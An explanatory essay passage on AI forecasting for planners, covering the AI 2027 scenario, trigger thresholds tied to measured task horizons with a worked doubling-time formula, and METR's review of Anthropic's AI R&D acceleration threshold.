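A fixed date lets many organisations work to one timetable. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers planned around it, which helped keep it true. Publishing an AI forecast can also make it less likely to come true. If AI Futures' warnings persuaded companies to pause, its 2027 date would pass without a superhuman AI researcher, even if the forecast had been right about what was technically possible.

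People can also misread a single date. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had to add a note that 2027 was its most likely year for AGI, not its median. The difference can be large when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In the 24-month example, the most likely arrival time is about 18 months, but the ability has only a 29% chance of arriving before then.

Scenarios are better for finding weaknesses in a plan. Sarma and colleagues compare them with military plans for a war over Taiwan, which officials prepare without first agreeing on how likely the war is. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that a detailed story is useful to think through even if it is unlikely. If a scenario contains five independent developments, each 80% likely, the chance that all five happen is only 33%.

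A detailed scenario can still help measure the pace of events. AI Futures Project estimated in August that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. But in the scenario, China's government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently did not happen. So a planner who relied on the scenario's technical pace could still prepare for the wrong political events.

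Planners also need more than one scenario because the timing is uncertain. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He rejects any plan that needs more time than that, and any plan that assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they don't.

A trigger ties action to a measurement instead of a date. The planner might decide to tighten security when models reach a certain time horizon, for instance. If preparation takes L months and the horizon doubles every D months, the trigger has to be at

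trigger horizon = dangerous horizon / 2^(L/D)

Suppose the dangerous horizon is a work month, or 167 hours, preparation takes a year, and the horizon doubles every four months. The planner then starts preparing when the measured horizon reaches 21 hours, which is three doublings short of 167. An error in the predicted date no longer matters, because the planner waits for the measurement, but an error in the doubling time still does. If the doubling time is 10% shorter than expected, the planner has 10.8 months instead of 12, and if progress becomes twice as fast, only six. With annual checks, all of that time could pass before the planner learns that the horizon has reached 21 hours, which is why Sarma and colleagues want more frequent monitoring.

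A 10% error matters most when a measurement is close to the trigger. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, the company gave a central estimate just below two. It considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report. A 10% error either way would put that figure anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2.

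In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded, in a comment quoted by thezvi, that Anthropic had apparently crossed that threshold. Outsiders can't settle the matter without the withheld evidence. McCandlish defends withholding it, arguing that the details could help other developers go faster too.

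Even an undisputed result may not lead to action. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own or automates more than half of AI research. But they advise against triggering a response automatically at these points, because AI has already passed professional exams and saturated difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. People argue about what a result means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. If the response is left open, the planner has to count the time spent arguing as part of L.

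A trigger also fails if its test saturates before a model reaches the trigger level. METR's older suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it couldn't have shown when a model reached the 21-hour trigger. Planners can reduce this risk by choosing a level well inside the test's range and naming a replacement test in advance. They can also agree to treat the trigger as reached if the test saturates before a replacement is ready.
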